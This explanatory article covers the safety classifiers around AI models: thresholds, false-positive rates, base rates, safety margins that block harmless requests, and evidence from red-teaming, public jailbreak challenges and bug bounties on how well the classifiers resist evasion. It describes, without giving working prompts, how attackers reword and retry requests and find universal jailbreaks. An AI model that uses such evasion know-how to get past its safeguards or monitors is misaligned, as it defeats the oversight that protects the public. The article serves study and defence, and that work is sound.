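# False positives and evasion resistance in the safety classifiers around AI models

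## What are safety classifiers, and how are their mistakes counted?

A safety classifier is an AI system, separate from the model it guards and usually smaller, that scores users' requests or the model's answers for danger and can stop the model from responding. AI developers run classifiers around their strongest models, mainly to keep those models from helping anyone build chemical or biological weapons or break into computers. Like a spam filter, a classifier can flag a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let harmful material through, which is a false negative or miss. A developer can usually reduce misses by accepting more false positives, and much of the argument about these systems concerns that tradeoff. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has mostly measured its own systems.

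### The path of a request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that has two classifiers with the main model between them. When a user sends a message, the input classifier reads all of it and produces a score for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system blocks the message before the main model can answer. Otherwise the main model starts to write, and the output classifier checks its response.

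Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Users see each token as it is written, so after every token the output classifier estimates, from the text so far, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

When an output classifier cuts an answer off, the user has already read the text before the cut. Sharma and colleagues measured how often that text is harmful, using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards). The system blocked 96.7% of them. The researchers took the answers that only the output classifier had caught, cut each one at the token where the classifier fired, and had a language model grade what remained. It graded 117 of these fragments as harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts. The software around a classifier can also fail. In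 an earlier test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a while one participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers.

Both classifiers are language models that the researchers trained on artificial examples. Another model generated the examples from a constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and blocked content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Some later systems replace the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request.

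When a classifier blocks a request, the software that called the model receives an ordinary successful response, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's developer documentation for two models released in June 2026. The response lists "refusal" as the reason for stopping and includes the name of the classifier that blocked the request. The software can then try the request on another Claude model, which is called fallback.

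### Refusals that come from the model

A "refusal" can also come from the main model itself, which developers train to turn down harmful requests and which would still do so without any classifiers. Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects on a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which outsiders tried to break the system for money. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these prompts. Safety training reduced that only to about 14%, while adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many participants had reworded their questions until little of the harmful meaning was left, so the relative reductions matter more here than the absolute rates.

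Anthropic's products show the same separation. According to the documentation, Claude Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use, has the capabilities of Claude Fable 5 without the safety classifiers. The launch announcement makes a slightly weaker claim, that the two are the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted "in some areas" for Mythos 5.

Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts that touch its usage policy, user wellbeing or bias in the system card for these models, the technical document that accompanies a release. This describes the model's trained behaviour, not the classifiers around it. A classifier could still block a user's requests several times a day, even if the model itself would have answered them.

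### Thresholds and the trade between errors

Someone has to pick a threshold before a classifier's scores can be used to decide which requests to block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacology student's question about how nerve agents act on the body scores 0.60, and a disguised request from someone who wants to make one scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.7 allows both. No threshold can block the disguised request and allow the student's question, because the question has the higher score. That would require a classifier that scored the disguised request higher than the question.

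The usual measures are ratios, each with its own denominator:

- The false-positive rate is the number of harmless items flagged, divided by all harmless items.
- Recall is the number of harmful items flagged, divided by all harmful items.
- Precision is the number of harmful items flagged, divided by everything flagged.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the classifier flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where the classifier flags everything and both are 100%. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal line between those points, while a good classifier's curve bows away from the diagonal towards full recall with no false positives.

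Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve, while better training can raise the curve. Published comparisons often change both at once. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave their red-teamers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, and later versions refused far less. But those versions had a longer list of harmless topics, more varied training data and new thresholds, so the refusal rates don't show how much the thresholds alone contributed.

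To choose a point on the curve, Sharma and colleagues set three limits on false positives. They then tested many combinations of input and output thresholds and, among those within the limits, kept the one with the highest recall on their jailbreak set. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model. On single-turn WildChat queries, it could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points. A developer who worries more about missing harmful requests than about user complaints can deliberately lower the threshold, blocking some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin.

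Outsiders can rarely draw the curve for a commercial system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that closed services such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure return no probability scores to developers, so nobody outside the company can compute a measure that spans all thresholds. An outside tester sees only one point on the curve, and that point can move. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, complains that any score for Fable 5 taken with the classifiers on may not hold later, because Anthropic can retune them whenever it likes.

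### Why most flags are false

Precision depends on how rare harmful requests are, which the ROC curve does not show. Suppose that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful (the 100 is made up for illustration) and that the classifier has a recall of 95%, so it catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it also flags about 38,000 harmless exchanges, so its precision is about 0.25%. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, and its precision rises to about 1.9%.

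The second setting wrongly flags about 33,000 fewer harmless exchanges, but about 98 of every 100 flags are still wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000. Better recall hardly helps, because catching all 100 harmful exchanges would only raise precision at the higher false-positive rate from 0.25% to 0.26%.

The same problem was described before language models, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which is about programs that watch computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson's example is a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector never misses an intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real.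 At a rate of one in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only some 2% of its alarms are real. Missing some intrusions matters much less. If the detector catches only 70% of them, the share of real alarms at the lower false-alarm rate falls from 66% to 58%. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a set of university lecture slides on computer security, draws on Axelsson's article for the base-rate problem and passes on the advice to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. In the earlier illustration, that gives 400 harmless exchanges stopped for each harmful one at the higher rate and 53 at the lower.

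Axelsson worried that a security officer who gets too many false alarms will stop looking, but a blocking classifier acts on every flag without an officer. The burden of low precision falls on the users it interrupts, so a precision that would make an alarm useless can be tolerable in a filter. It stops being tolerable if the company starts to treat flags as evidence about people. In a 2025 post, Anthropic suggests investigating users who set off the classifiers repeatedly. Repeated flags are much better evidence than one flag, but a working toxicologist would set off the classifiers repeatedly too.

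### Why published figures do not compare

The rates of 0.38% and 0.05% reported in papers are not strictly false-positive rates. Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and found that the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, above what the model already refused. Anthropic wrote in its post that the increase was not statistically significant.

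A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month of live traffic. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, though the distinction makes little difference where harmful requests are very rare. The paper compares it with the older figure, restated as a "refusal rate" of 0.38%, which would mean the new system refuses between seven and eight times less often. Other measurements in the paper suggest a smaller improvement. The researchers also built a version of the older two-classifier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The newest system refuses about a third less than that, and one intermediate design refused only 0.036%. These rates don't measure the paper's gains in computational efficiency and resistance to attack. They also depend on the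 traffic used. The researchers had set the older design's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and its refusal rate on production traffic was about a quarter lower.

The word "flag" has more than one meaning. In the newest system, a first check that uses little compute flags about 5.5% of traffic and passes it to a more accurate second check. Only the final decision counts towards the 0.05% figure.

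For Fable 5, the company changed the unit to sessions, reporting in its launch announcement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of them. A session can include many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a session of 40 exchanges would have nearly a 4% chance of at least one, and a developer could truthfully advertise the same classifier with either number. In practice, flags are not independent, because they cluster in the work of people whose subject is near the boundary of what the classifier blocks. The average across sessions can therefore be low even when some users are blocked constantly.

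In August 2026 Anthropic changed the unit again. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The denominator is the number of fallbacks before the update, and without that number nobody can work out what share of harmless biology questions the classifier still stops.

Some benchmarks produce higher false positive rates by design, because they collect harmless prompts that a crude filter would flag. The same classifier could have a rate of 5% on OR-Bench and 0.5% on everyday conversations. Ordinary benchmarks can produce stranger results. The Batch charted how often Fable 5 fell back to another model during independent tests, and the rate was 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder form of this in 2025, when refusals rose more noticeably among chemistry-related questions than in traffic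 as a whole.

### Recall against people who adapt

Recall has a similar weakness, since it is measured only on the harmful prompts the tester happened to collect. In Anthropic's tests from early 2025, for example, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The company then put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than a single answer.

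The 4.4% figure was correct for a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker can change a prompt after it fails. Even at 95% recall, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. A person who sees which attempts fail should do better than that, and can reuse whatever works. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in June 2026, when it apologized for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. Willison (2026) quoted the apology on his weblog: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." However, a dangerous project needs many correct answers and a lucky miss supplies only one, which is why testers put so much weight on universal jailbreaks.

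The results for Fable 5 show the same pattern. One of Anthropic's external partners sent it single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some combined with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Recall looks perfect on that test, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing.

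Live testing is the better guide, but its results depend on who attacks the system. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack one of their intermediate systems, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system after substantial effort.

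## Why would a developer block requests it thinks are harmless?

A threshold that works well on ordinary traffic can be too high once people adapt to the classifier. A developer can allow for this by lowering the threshold in advance, knowing that the classifier will then block many requests the developer believes are harmless. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 and explained the decision in several posts in the summer of 2026.

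### What the safety margin contains

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the main statement of this policy, explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably harmless, to allow for misses and jailbreaks. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin. It gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model had at launch, and expected the false positives to frustrate users.

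In a second post, in July, Anthropic sorted requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders. Writing ransomware is an example.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.
- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
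- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop all prohibited and high-risk requests. So that fewer high-risk requests get through, it also blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk ones, though it expects to allow many and gives no percentage. These blocked low-risk requests make up most of the margin. Benign requests should pass, and Anthropic attributes any that are blocked to the margin as well.

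A more accurate classifier could let through requests in the margin, since they carry little danger in themselves. It wouldn't necessarily help a penetration tester whose requests Fable 5 blocks. The same words could come from an attacker or from someone the system's owner has hired, and the text often doesn't show which. Better training can't supply that information. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it has better ways to restrict it to people it trusts.

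A developer can adjust the safety margin from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes "a wider safety margin", which Anthropic chose because the new model is better at cyberattacks. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. These statements are compatible but hard to interpret. The card doesn't name the model whose margin was narrower (probably Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often). Anthropic had also changed its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which removes some blocks without changing the threshold. And the card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which could exclude some requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

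### The argument for a margin

The case for a margin depends on three claims about classifiers and the people who try to get past them:

1. Classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary, where harmful and harmless requests look alike.
2. Evasion makes a harmful request look more harmless, which lowers its score.
3. The score usually falls by a limited amount, so a lower threshold still catches many of the disguised requests.

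Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains some evidence for the claim about the boundary. It describes a test by an outside company, ALICE, mostly on an older model with very similar safeguards. ALICE found that the classifiers blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned harmful tasks. The card gives no rates for either result.

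Anthropic wrote in August that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Biology makes this easier because legitimate work often involves dangerous material. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. This is the company's own assessment of its adversaries, but it fits the red-teaming data from Sharma and colleagues, in which participants seem to have reworded their prompts so heavily that even a model with no safety training seldom gave a harmful answer. If so, a lower threshold for blocking helps because attackers must make their requests look more innocent, which tends to make the answers less useful to them.

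The claim that scores fall by a limited amount is harder to check from outside, because users can see that a classifier has fired but not what score it gave. Anthropic supports the claim by pointing out that many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour.

Even if all three claims are true, a developer has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Suppose it judges one miss to be as bad as 10,000 false positives. To minimize expected harm, it should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold are harmless, and the developer knows this. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it would block only requests with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, so it would block fewer harmless ones. Both ratios are invented, and the true one is very hard to estimate. Anthropic's stated reason for its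 broad biology safeguards was that misuse in that field could be catastrophic, which implies a very high ratio.

### A worked model

A simple model illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of a margin. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless requests and m = 5 for harmful ones. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A threshold of t then flags 1 − Φ(t) of harmless requests and Φ(m − t) of harmful ones.

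With the threshold at 3, the false-positive rate is 0.135% and recall is 97.7%. Now suppose attackers find a way to lower the scores of their requests by 2, so the harmful mean falls from 5 to 3. Recall drops to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 1.65 raises recall to about 91%, but the classifier then flags about 5% of harmless requests.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall without evasion | Recall with evasion | Average tries per success, with evasion |
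|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135% | 97.7% | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.9% | 84.1% | 6 |
| 1.65 | 4.9% | 99.96% | 91.1% | 11 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 99.997% | 97.7% | 44 |

Nearly all of the benefit of lowering the threshold from 3 to 1.65 comes from catching harmful requests written to evade the classifier. On plain harmful requests, recall rises by little more than two percentage points, while the classifier flags about 37 times as many harmless requests. Someone who tested it only on plain harmful requests would reasonably conclude that the developer was being overcautious.

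Each step down in the threshold also adds more false positives per point of recall gained. Going from 3 to 2 adds 34 percentage points of recall against evasion and about two points of false positives. Going from 2 to 1 adds about 14 points of each. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, that second step blocks a huge number of harmless users for each additional attacker it stops.

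In this model, the evasion lowers a request's score by 2, so it gets a request through if the undisguised score was less than 2 above the threshold. With a threshold of 3, that covers scores up to 5, which include half of all harmful requests, while with a threshold of 1.65 it covers scores up to 3.65, which include only 9%. At the lower threshold, the evasion is close to what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, one that gets into the safety margin and no further. At the end of June, the company thought all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 were minor.

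The developer needs a margin because the two groups of scores are close together. If harmful requests had a mean of 7, the same evasion would lower it to 5, and a threshold of 3 would still catch 97.7% of them while flagging only 0.135% of harmless requests. A developer that could train such a classifier wouldn't need to lower the threshold to handle evasion of this strength.

### Releasing before the classifier is ready

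Anthropic accepted blocking some harmless requests so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. In its August post on biology, it wrote that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. At launch, Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company might block some benign requests at first because it wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

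On this view, the alternative to a wide margin was no public release. That is plausible, since in April Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, an earlier model with similar abilities, to a small group of organisations. With fallback, a blocked user usually still gets an answer from an older Claude model, which is roughly what they would have had without Fable 5. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in an early release, and the argument gets weaker the longer users have to wait for a better classifier that allows a narrower margin.

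The margin can also grow after launch. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for all users until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

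By Anthropic's account, the model had only done routine defensive work, and every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say by how much. Anthropic blocked something it considered low-risk, and the pressure to do so seems to have come at least partly from a government that could keep the model off the market.

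Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Anthropic's safeguards restricting the use of Fable 5 to develop rival AI models, which were hidden at first. When the company made them visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. Making safeguards visible encourages people to probe them, and blocking a wider margin of requests is one way to prepare for that.

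### When evasion is stronger than the margin

The worked model assumed that evasion lowers scores by 2. If it lowers them by 4, a threshold of 1.65 catches only about 26% of harmful requests. If it lowers them by 5, harmful and harmless requests have the same distribution of scores, and recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the developer would have to block half of all harmless requests to catch half of the attacks. A margin of any practical size therefore protects only against evasion that still leaves harmful requests scoring higher, on average, than harmless ones.

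Some real attempts get past even a wide safety margin. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about cyberattacks, although they had not reliably completed long tasks with it by the time it was released.

Attackers can also try again. If a classifier blocks 91% of disguised requests and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 20 tries has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. One success takes 11 tries on average, compared with 2 before the developer lowered the threshold. Ten separate answers take about 113 tries, compared with 20. The lower threshold makes both attacks between five and six times as long, but it also produces 37 times as many false positives.

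Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same text again will usually produce the same score, so an attacker gains little from repetition and has to adapt. The calculation's percentages also aren't estimates for Fable 5. In a public bug bounty on an older model with similar safeguards, people made about 100,000 attempts at harmful tasks and only two succeeded, whereas a 9% success rate would have produced about 9,000 successes. The calculation still shows why lowering the threshold can't stop every attack. As long as each new attempt has some fixed chance of success, an attacker who makes enough of them will eventually succeed.

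Anthropic measures the strength of its cyber safeguards by how much effort and expertise and how many attempts it takes to get past them. In its system card for Fable 5, the company said it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by leading experts. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it was likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

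### Who pays for the margin

One objection is that the margin blocks harmless requests every day, while a determined attacker just keeps trying. It also affects some harmless users more than others. In the worked model, suppose that harmless requests from security professionals have a mean score of 1 instead of 0, because their work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. At a threshold of 3, the classifier flags 2.3% of these requests. At 1.65 it flags about 26% of them, compared with one in 20 harmless requests from the average user.

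Fable 5's early filters also blocked questions that had almost nothing to do with danger. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking "What is protein?" switched the writer to the less capable model. By the time he published the article, the same question got a normal answer. He judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

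Anthropic replies that slower attacks are easier to detect. The worked model supports this up to a point. At a threshold of 3, an attacker whose evasion lowers scores by 2 sets off the classifier once, on average, before the first success. At 1.65, the attacker sets it off about ten times. Ten flags in eleven requests would stand out even among the security professionals, who would average about three. But the company has to connect those requests to the same person, and someone has to look at the pattern. Partly for this reason, Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says this will help it find attacks spread over many requests and identify and reduce false positives.

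The company has since published figures for one of its monitoring methods. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, to assess briefly whether the conversation might be harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so a harmful conversation that both systems failed to flag would not count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. That is better evidence that the method adds something, though it also comes from the company itself.

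Evasion probably lowers these rates too. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to bypass the safeguards. But even weak monitoring is much more likely to catch an attacker who makes more attempts. Suppose it catches only 20% of an attacker's conversations, each independently, and each attempt is a separate conversation. The chance of catching at least one is 36% over two attempts and 91% over eleven. At a false-positive rate of 1%, though, most flags would be wrong because harmful conversations are so rare, and reviewers would depend heavily on the priority scores.

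A developer could also monitor requests in the margin without blocking them. In the worked model, it could block at 3 and only record requests that scored between 1.65 and 3. Harmless users in that range would still get answers, and the developer would see 91% of disguised attempts, but half of all disguised attempts would succeed. Blocking gives the monitors more time to notice an attacker before the first success. Whether that justifies refusing harmless users depends on what the attacker wants. If an attacker needs the model's help throughout a long cyberattack, the developer can still cut off access partway through. Monitoring does much less against someone who needs only one or two answers, because the review happens after the model has responded.

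## How much resistance have higher false-positive rates bought in tests?

If the argument for a safety margin is right, a classifier that blocks more harmless requests should also be harder to evade. The cleanest test would run one classifier at several thresholds, let people attack it at each one, and compare how long they took to evade it. Anthropic has had people attack several systems with very different false-positive rates, but those systems differed in far more than their thresholds. Academic researchers have varied the threshold alone, but only against prewritten attacks.

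### The 2025 prototype

Sharma and colleagues trained their prototype's classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from the constitution. They filtered out accidental refusals and created variants of the remaining examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model write new attacks, and they added ordinary harmless material so that the classifiers would learn not to flag it. Both classifiers were fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded.

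The team set the thresholds to prioritize resistance, which led to a refusal rate of about 44%. That rate was too high for a commercial product, but the system was a good test of how much protection a very cautious system can give.

For two months, outsiders tried to get the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 were active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

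Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safety training would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the standard was full detail, no report met it on more than five questions, and the most successful participant met it on six across all of their reports. Only four reports contained a useful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest, so a different set of ten could have produced a different result.

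The grading probably overstated the attackers' success, because a long answer could score points without being of much practical use. However, participants qualified for payment with half the full detail, so they had little reason to try for more.

Partial answers help less when a project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues imagined a process in which every step has to work, and assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with help from an unguarded model. For the guarded model, they used their best participant's results to assume a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. A fully detailed answer still gives 95% success, but a half-detailed one gives 50%, so the average success rate per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing drops from about 8% to about two in a million. The researchers also simulated the process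 and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Over five steps, the chance only drops from 77% to 27%.

The huge reduction therefore comes mostly from the number of steps. The calculation assumes that nobody can recover from a failed step by asking again, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. It doesn't show how much of the protection came from refusing 44% of traffic, because the same people never tested a less cautious prototype.

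### The later version

The version that Sharma and colleagues proposed for actual use raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, let through 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks and required 23.7% more computation. Comparing these results with the prototype's could suggest, perhaps wrongly, that Anthropic eliminated nearly all the false positives while giving up very little resistance.

The two results don't support that conclusion, because the tests were too different to compare directly. The prototype covered four kinds of weapon, and the people attacking it had weeks to adapt. The later version covered only chemical weapons, and a program attacked it by combining known techniques. The tests also defined success differently. An attack on the prototype succeeded if the answer earned half the score of an unguarded answer, while an attack on the later version succeeded if the answer covered at least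 a quarter of the expected topics, including two harmful ones.

For a closer comparison, the researchers used their improved methods to train classifiers on the prototype's subject matter, then ran a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts through both systems. The improved classifiers let fewer attacks through, although the researchers describe the two systems as equally robust in an appendix to the paper. The improved classifiers' false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, roughly a twenty-fifth of the prototype's refusal rate.

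So most of the prototype's false positives did nothing to stop these prompts. But the red-teamers had written the prompts to exploit the prototype's mistakes, and the improved classifiers presumably made different ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had targeted the new system. The prototype also let through only about 0.5% of the prompts, so any difference would have been hard to see.

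Better training explains at least some of the improvement. In a separate experiment on the chemical-weapons classifiers, adding training examples generated from a list of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that identifies harmless content more accurately can use a lower threshold without exceeding the limit on false positives.

### The public demonstration

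In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which people could attack a system of the newer kind. They found one universal jailbreak and another that Anthropic considered borderline. Nearly 14,000 people tried the demonstration, spending more than 10,000 hours in total. Anthropic counted 339 of them as serious participants, meaning they had passed at least one question, and estimated that this group spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

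The numbers are too small to show that the cautious prototype was more resistant than the more permissive demonstration system, even though only the prototype survived testing. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at an average rate of one every 3,700 hours, a 4,700-hour test would find none about 28% of the time. The prototype could easily have had the same resistance as the demonstration system and been lucky.

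Conditions in the demonstration also favoured the attackers. An automated grader told them right away whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a real weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have patched them as it learned from failed attempts. The top prize was higher too, at $20,000. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which covered classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its post on the demonstration gives no false-positive rate for the system, so even a clear difference in resistance could not have been compared with a change in false positives.

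### Claude Fable 5 at launch

The launch announcement for Fable 5, which has a much wider margin, describes several tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The test most like the earlier programmes was an external bug bounty, in which people spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

If successes arrive at random, a thousand hours without one rules out only rates higher than about one every 330 hours, with 95% confidence. At the rate of the 2025 demonstration, about three in four tests of this length would find no success. Hours are also a crude measure of effort, because so much depends on who is attacking. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short time, while the other outside organisations that Anthropic engaged had found none on long tasks.

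Another test used an automated red-teamer, an AI system that tried to get the model to complete a short task related to offensive cybersecurity. The red-teamer had 400 turns and could back up or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. This design is useful because the attacker adapts and Anthropic can repeat the procedure on different models. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier generally available models. However, the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real use, and one of the comparison models, Opus 4.6, had no classifiers that block cyber requests. On more complex tasks, Anthropic reported no successful jailbreaks of the production system.

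The perfect score against 30 public jailbreak techniques came from an external partner, which judged Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The result is weak evidence that the width of the margin helped, because developers can train their classifiers on public techniques and a narrower margin might also have stopped all 30.

Claims from outside the official programmes are hard to assess. Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. At the end of June, the company still knew of no universal jailbreak.

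The tests suggest that Fable 5 was harder to get past than its predecessors, but they can't show how much the wider margin contributed. Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and the classifiers were new and covered more activities. The system that Cunningham and colleagues described earlier in 2026 suggests that a wide margin may not be necessary, since it held up well against paid attackers while refusing very few requests.

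### Comparisons of open guardrail models

Several companies publish safety classifiers that anyone can download, usually called guardrail models, so researchers can test many of them on the same prompts. Young (2025) tested ten on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The table converts his accuracy figures into false-positive rates and recall.

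| Guardrail model | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 2.7% | 21.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 4.1% | 32.2% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 5.7% | 44.9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 8.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8.8% | 82.0% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 10.2% | 44.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 12.0% | 77.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 34.3% | 49.9% |
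| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 35.9% | 57.6% |

Down to Qwen3Guard-8B in the table, recall rises whenever the false-positive rate does. Below that, the pattern no longer holds. Two models flag more than a third of harmless prompts and still miss around half of the harmful ones. The rank correlation across all ten models is about 0.64, where 1 would mean that the two rates always rise together. A higher false-positive rate therefore generally goes with better recall, but it can also be a sign of a bad classifier.

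Qwen3Guard-8B offers the best compromise, missing about 18% of harmful prompts and flagging about 9% of harmless ones. Its advantage disappeared on 145 prompts new to the study, nearly all of them harmful, where its accuracy was 33.8%, compared with 91.0% on prompts from public collections. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Qwen3Guard-8B may have seen some of the public prompts in training, or it may have learned their style, but Young can't tell which.

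Young's exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. His text reports a 12.5% miss rate for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, but his table implies about 50%. This model sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, so the gap may come from outputs that were neither a yes nor a no. He also tested only single prompts in English, and nobody adapted an attack after it failed.

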